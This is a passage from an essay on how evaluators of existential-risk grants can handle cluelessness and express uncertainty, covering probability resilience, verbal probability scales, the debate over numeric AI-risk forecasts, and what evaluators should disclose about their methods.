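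An action's indirect effects over centuries may be much larger than its intended effect, and nobody may be able to tell whether they are good or bad. This problem, called cluelessness, goes beyond disagreement over one probability. Greaves distinguishes simple cases from complex ones. In simple cases, there is no more reason to expect good surprises than bad ones, so the two cancel. In complex cases, there are real reasons on each side and no clear way to weigh them. The laboratory training scheme is a complex case because it could prevent leaks but could also make risky experiments look safe enough for governments to fund more of them.

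If an evaluator is clueless about a grant's total effect, neither funding nor refusing it is better in expectation. Andreas Mogensen has argued that this, combined with maximality (the rule that an option is permissible unless some alternative is better on every reasonable assignment of probabilities), could undermine many of the charity rankings effective altruists rely on. Some respond by giving more weight to effects they can foresee, or to projects that help people learn and keep their options open. The usual objection is that the same argument would apply to refusing a grant or even buying lunch, which also have effects over centuries, yet most people believe they can still make better and worse choices.

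In 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni argued that unawareness, where some important outcomes have not occurred to anyone, undermines comparisons of expected value for anyone who cares about the whole future. To calculate an expected value, an evaluator needs a list of outcomes, and the missing ones may matter most. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, use "ignorance" for a similar condition, in which people cannot meaningfully specify even a plausible range. They name imprecise probabilities and robust decision-making as approaches to severe uncertainty, but leave both out of their main comparison because they align only partly with the methods risk managers commonly use.

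The disagreement is about what to assume about the missing effects. Suppose they could raise or lower the value of the restricted virus project by up to 2 basis points. An evaluator who expects them to average zero can ignore them and fund the project, but one who sees no basis for that assumption has to add the whole range. The project's effect then runs from an increase in risk of 1.9 basis points to a reduction of 2.8, so it is no longer clearly better than refusal. Assuming an average of zero needs a reason, since people who propose projects may be better at imagining benefits than harms. But a range of 2 basis points is just as much of a guess, and a wide enough range would make every comparison inconclusive.

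Evidence can narrow this dispute a little. An evaluator can ask several outsiders to name effects the proposal leaves out. If the tenth person still names a large new one, the list is incomplete. The evaluator can also check old grant files to see how often projects had effects nobody had predicted, and whether those effects were mostly good or bad. This only works for effects that appeared within a few years.

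## Stating how uncertain the judgement is

A funder who reads "we recommend this grant" cannot tell whether the evaluator spent an afternoon or a year on it, or whether the case depends on a good trial or a persuasive phone call. To decide how far to change their mind, a funder who had thought the project was a bad idea needs to know what evidence the evaluator had, how well the evaluator understood it, and what the recommendation leaves out.

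### Reasoning transparency

In *Reasoning Transparency*, an essay for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2017) mainly recommended that people who write such reports open with a summary of their conclusions, show which considerations matter most to those conclusions, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what support they have for it.

Muehlhauser criticised his own report on whether carbohydrates cause obesity for not making clear that randomised trials had influenced his conclusion more than anything else. A reader who found a fault in one of the trials would not have known how much it mattered.

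A claim may rest on a careful reading of a study the writer is qualified to assess, a quick look at one they barely understand, an expert's opinion, or a general intuition. Muehlhauser once guessed that developing a better way to measure sleep would cost $2 million to $20 million. He added that the figures came from vague memories of conversations and might be wrong by a factor of ten. Without that caveat, readers could have mistaken the range for a calculated estimate.

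He also quotes an author whose view was "based on a large number of undocumented conversations" and who therefore didn't expect to convince many readers. The author then separated the well-supported parts of the argument from those that relied on information the author could not fully share. This is better than a confident summary, because readers know which parts they have to take on trust. But they still don't know whether the author spoke to ten people or 100, or whether most of those people worked together. An evaluator can usually give the numbers and describe the people without naming them.

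Full transparency takes a lot of work. Muehlhauser's extreme example is GiveWell's review of the Against Malaria Foundation, which had 125 endnotes. Open Philanthropy considers near-complete explanation appropriate for GiveWell, which exists mainly to advise the public, but not for Open Philanthropy itself. An evaluator with a single client can also leave out the support for minor claims, since the client can ask about them.

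One reader of Muehlhauser's essay objected that a statement of confidence adds nothing, because nobody can verify it and writers may use it to look careful or humble. That is a fair objection to a bare "I am fairly confident" from someone with no record of scored forecasts. It is weaker when the writer describes the work done, because few people would make up a statement like "I read only the abstracts" to impress a funder, even though it is also hard to verify.

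### A probability, its resilience and the evidence behind it

A probability is more resilient the less we expect it to move when more evidence arrives. Suppose two evaluators each report a 10 per cent chance that a training scheme will work. The first has records of 100 earlier schemes, ten of which succeeded. The second has equally reliable records of ten earlier schemes, one of which succeeded. Both then learn that three more schemes have succeeded.

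| | First evaluator | Second evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Report today | 10/100 = 10% | 1/10 = 10% |
| After three more successes | 13/103 = 13% | 4/13 = 31% |

If the funder needs a 25 per cent chance of success, both reports justify refusing funding today. But a few more results could reverse the decision only in the second case, so further research is much more valuable there.

An estimate's resilience, meaning how little it is likely to change, is separate from the quality of the evidence for it. An expert may give a 10 per cent chance that the survivors of a pandemic would never rebuild civilisation, and expect to give the same figure in ten years because nothing is likely to happen that would test it. That estimate is resilient, but the evidence for it is poor. An estimate from a well-run trial may have good support and still change next month, when a larger trial reports. A statement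 of resilience should therefore name the evidence or the amount of work that might change the estimate.

Kutej and Rass also separate the likelihood of an event from the confidence that the estimate deserves. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes an American intelligence report that did not separate the two. The report, on Russian interference in the 2016 election, defined 14 terms for probability but used none of them in its key judgements. Instead, the CIA and FBI expressed "high confidence" that President Putin wanted to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency expressed "moderate confidence". Readers could not tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim less probable or the evidence weaker.

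Some experts avoid stating probabilities because they feel that a number conveys more precision than is warranted, according to *Communicating Uncertainty*. Others round the number or replace it with a phrase like "fairly unlikely". This discards part of their best guess without showing how unsure they are, since "about 10 per cent" could mean 9 to 11 per cent or 3 to 30. Rounding a best guess of 7 per cent to 10 also raises every later product that includes it by 43 per cent.

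The evaluator can avoid both problems by giving the best guess and its resilience: "7 per cent, but another week's work would probably leave me somewhere between 3 and 15." Muehlhauser gives a similar example from Open Philanthropy, which put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". More work can also make an estimate less certain. In another of Muehlhauser's examples, David Roodman raised his estimate of the chance per decade of an extreme solar storm from 0.33 to 0.70 per cent, and the top of his 95 per cent interval rose from 4.0 to 11.6 per cent.

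An evaluator's estimate should equal the probability-weighted average of the estimates that further work might produce. If there is a one in five chance that a month's work would raise a 10 per cent estimate to 30 per cent, the other outcomes must lower it to 5 per cent on average, because 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10. An evaluator who expects further work to raise the estimate on average should raise it now.

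Stating resilience makes sentences longer and would waste time on figures that hardly affect the decision. The range is also a guess, but an evaluator who keeps old estimates can check how often the revised figures stayed within the ranges.

### Official scales

Some organisations give their probability words fixed meanings. The table compares the standard that American intelligence agencies adopted in 2015 with the one used in the assessment completed in 2023 by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research.

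| Term | American intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance (IPCC: exceptionally unlikely) | 1–5% | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance (IPCC: about as likely as not) | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Almost certain (IPCC: virtually certain) | 95–99% | 99–100% |

An event with a 60 per cent chance is "likely" in an intelligence report but not in an IPCC report. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". Neither scale is much use for existential risk. The IPCC's "exceptionally unlikely", for example, covers both a 1 per cent risk and a 0.01 per cent risk, but a project that cut the first by a tenth would be worth 100 times as much as one that cut the second by a tenth.

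The IPCC has a second scale for the support behind a finding. It rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then uses both ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence. Evaluators who rely on interviews would benefit from rating evidence and agreement separately too. If six experts agreed but all relied on one report, the agreement would be rated high and the evidence limited.

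GRADE, a system that many medical guideline panels use, rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. It has no level for expert opinion, so a panel has to look for the observations behind the opinion and rate those, as Schünemann and colleagues did with doctors' reports on a rare blood-clotting disease. A single GRADE rating for a whole existential-risk project would nearly always be "very low", which wouldn't help a funder choose between projects. Rating each claim separately is more informative. The evidence that training reduces mistakes might be rated "moderate", while the evidence that fewer mistakes would prevent extinction should be rated "very low".

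### How readers interpret the words

Fixed definitions help only if readers use them. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports, such as a warning that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. They randomly assigned each person to one of four ways of presenting the official range, then asked for the lowest, highest and best estimate of the probability the report's writers meant.

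| Presentation | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates within the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table of definitions | 39% | 64% |
| Range appears when the reader points at the word | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

The overlap is the part that two ranges share, divided by the whole span they cover. For example, if a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 per cent and the official range is 5 to 20 per cent, the ranges share 10 points of a 19-point span, so the overlap is 53 per cent.

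Fewer than half of the people given a link to the definitions opened it, so an evaluator shouldn't rely on a glossary at the back of a report. Readers also disagreed more about what "unlikely" and "very unlikely" mean than about what "likely" and "very likely" mean. The standard deviation of their best estimates was about 21 percentage points for the negative terms and about 13 for the positive ones. This matters for existential risk because most of the probabilities are low.

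Other terms are even less clear. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which people used or interpreted "possible" to mean anything from 17 to 89 per cent, with an average of 42. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, found that people took "rare" to mean 10 per cent on average. If a report called a 0.01 per cent risk "rare", a reader who took the word to mean 10 per cent would overestimate the risk a thousandfold.

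Writers may not notice the problem in their own work. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several literature reviews which found that each person tends to use a probability word consistently, but that people differ substantially in how they use it. Some other studies dispute that individuals are consistent.

An evaluator who expresses a probability in both words and numbers should put the number first. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment in which, when people read "unlikely (20% chance)", they tended to think of outcomes at the very end of the possible range or beyond it. When they read "20% chance (unlikely)", their answers were spread fairly evenly around the correct one.

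Stating a judgement as a number makes it easier to interpret, but not more accurate. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* points out that people's intuitive probabilities tend to be overconfident when researchers compare them with what happened.

### The dispute over numbers

The strongest case against using numbers for existential risk concerns public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways: from past frequencies, from a reliable theory, or from personal judgement. Asteroid forecasts can use the first two. Forecasters of extinction from AI have no comparable past events or adequate theory to draw on, so their probabilities are guesses based on personal judgement, and people may trust them too much because they are expressed as numbers.

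The guesses also vary widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent, while the median superforecaster said 0.38 per cent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that estimates can differ because people assume different things about misuse, safeguards and recovery, which may explain some of this spread. But the tournament gave everyone the same definition of extinction and the same date, so much of the disagreement is probably about the risk itself.

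Narayanan and Kapoor think a government needs a better justification than a rough probability before it restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting the release of AI models. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, so their argument doesn't rule out using a rough probability to choose between two research grants. It does apply if the grant would pay for a campaign to pass a restrictive law, because the government would then need reasons it could give to the people the law would burden.

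They also argue that evaluators cannot tell from a forecaster's record whether the forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same except that they never go below 1 per cent. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, and the two forecasters answer different questions. To be 95 per cent sure that the better forecaster would score higher, an evaluator would need about 100 million forecasts with a logarithmic scoring rule, or about a trillion with the Brier score.

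These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same questions, luck would affect them almost equally, and a rough calculation suggests that about 100,000 questions would be enough to detect exaggeration with the logarithmic rule. If all the questions were about events with a true probability below 1 per cent, about 1,000 would be enough. Exaggeration is therefore detectable in principle in forecasts of rare industrial accidents, for instance, but not in forecasts of existential risk, because there are far too few comparable hazards.

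Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people who avoid numbers make forecasts anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much. The objection is good because their claim is also a judgement about an unprecedented event. A claim made in words can be a guess without looking like one, but it doesn't follow that a numerical guess is good enough to justify a law.

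Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, uses one of its forecasts as evidence. In mid-December 2021, the site's users gave a 34 per cent chance that Russia would invade Ukraine. On 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion, they gave 70 per cent. Published commentary over the same period ranged from a "distinct possibility" to a flat denial. The numbers were easier to follow and compare than the commentary, but this is one successful forecast, chosen after the invasion, about an event only weeks away.

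A mistake in one of Hickman's examples is better evidence for using numbers. Hickman imagines someone who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million, expects a certain kind of cyberattack with 1 per cent probability, and would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent because the cases that include an attack contribute 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, to the risk, which is ten times the supposed total. Nobody could have found the error if the person had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "worrying" instead.

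Friedman and colleagues tested whether vague language loses useful information. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2015. They divided the probability scale into categories, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, and measured how much worse the Brier scores became.

| Categories | Average loss, all forecasters | Average loss, superforecasters |
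|---|---|---|
| Seven, as in the American intelligence standard | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Three, like low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two, like "we believe" and "we do not believe" | 31.4% | 562% |

The superforecasters' losses in accuracy look enormous partly because their original errors were small. For forecasters in general, seven well-defined categories were nearly as good as exact numbers, but two or three were much worse. This is a strong reason to avoid "we believe", but only a weak reason to prefer "12 per cent" to "very unlikely (5–20 per cent)".

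The forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the questions closed, so the study cannot show whether precise forecasts about 2100 contain any information. It may also understate how much rounding can mislead a funder. Replacing a forecast of 0.01 per cent with 3 per cent, the midpoint of the lowest intelligence category, worsens the Brier score by only 0.0009 if the event doesn't happen, but it would make the estimated value of a project that prevents the event 300 times as high.

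Numbers can still mislead readers who have no sense of scale. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how Lina Khan, then head of America's Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15 per cent. An evaluator can reduce this problem by giving the figure, calling it a guess if it is one, and explaining what it implies for the decision. If a project would burden the public, the evaluator should also report whether the case for it holds at a much lower estimate of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help across a range of estimates, and want forecasters to explain their process and evidence.

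### What to disclose

Readers can correct for a biased sample of experts only if they know how the evaluator chose it. If an evaluator approaches 20 experts, eight reply and six of them support the project, "three quarters of experts were in favour" describes only those who replied. Denkenberger and colleagues disclosed how few researchers had answered their poll on resilient foods and how many of those had ties to ALLFED, so readers could judge how much weight to give the results.

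A short note on method can cover most of what a reader needs:

- how many people the evaluator approached, how they found them, and how many refused or did not reply
- which experts, and which evaluators, would gain or lose from the decision
- how long the work took, and what the evaluator believed at the start
- what the evaluator cannot quote, and how it changed the conclusion
- which AI tools the evaluator used, for what, and who checked the results

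The evaluator's starting view is easy to forget. In his report on consciousness, Muehlhauser disclosed that he had accepted its four main assumptions before he began. He came away more convinced of them, but warned that this might be confirmation bias. A funder should likewise give less weight to an evaluator's approval of a project after six interviews if the evaluator liked it from the start.

The evaluator can protect an expert who spoke in confidence and still disclose how their comments affected the judgement, as in "A confidential objection lowered our estimate from 25 to 20 per cent." The reader can't judge the objection, but can see that the decision depends on it. If that sentence would identify the expert, the evaluator should leave out the figures.

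Fairless (2026) argues in *Reasoning transparency demands AI-use disclosure* that writers should disclose their use of AI, because language models make convincing mistakes and readers need to know how sceptical to be. A commenter objected that this is like disclosing which word processor someone used, since the author is responsible for the claims either way. Fairless replied that a reader faced with 80 pages of calculations would want to know if the author had used a calculator that made random errors.

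A funder learns nothing about a project from knowing that a language model corrected the spelling, but using one to summarise interviews is more serious. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites research in which models interpreted probability words much as people do, except that models' existing beliefs about a statement distorted their interpretation far more than people's beliefs did. If an expert calls a leak "unlikely" and a model turns this into a percentage, the figure may partly reflect the model's own opinion, so the evaluator should ask the expert for the number.

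### A good statement and a bad one

Here is how an evaluator might report on the imagined training scheme for virus laboratories:

> We recommend funding a $1 million pilot of the training scheme rather than the full $10 million scheme. We give the full scheme a 20 per cent chance of cutting infections by a quarter within five years, and it needs a 25 per cent chance to justify its cost. That threshold assumes that success would lower existential risk by 0.4 basis points, which is our weakest figure because experts' guesses ran from 0.04 to 4. A successful pilot would raise our 20 per cent estimate to about 47, and a failed one would lower it to about 9. Our main evidence is a similar course abroad that reduced errors in drills. We read its report but did not check its data. We approached 14 specialists, seven of them through other interviewees. Six agreed to talk, and one of them hopes to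 teach the course. A confidential objection led us to lower our estimate from 25 to 20 per cent. A language model transcribed the calls, and we checked every number against the recordings.

A worse statement could come from exactly the same work:

> We consulted extensively with leading experts, who were broadly supportive of the training scheme. Evidence from abroad also suggests that such training works. We believe the scheme is promising, with a real possibility of substantially reducing existential risk. We have moderate confidence in this assessment and recommend supporting the scheme, ideally starting with a pilot.

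The second statement never gives the chance of success, so the funder cannot see that it is too low to justify the full scheme. "Moderate confidence" could describe either the probability or the evidence. "Ideally" makes the pilot sound optional, although it is the only part worth paying for now. The evidence that training "works" is that the foreign course reduced errors in drills, but a reader could take "works" to mean that training prevents infections. "Broadly supportive" leaves out the eight people who did not talk to the evaluator and the one who hopes to teach the course.

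The first statement also lets the funder disagree usefully. If the funder thinks the reduction in existential risk is 0.04 basis points, the full scheme would be worth at most $4 million, less than it costs, and even the pilot would be a waste of money. If the funder thinks it is 4 basis points, the scheme needs only a 2.5 per cent chance of success to justify its cost, and waiting for a pilot may not be worthwhile.
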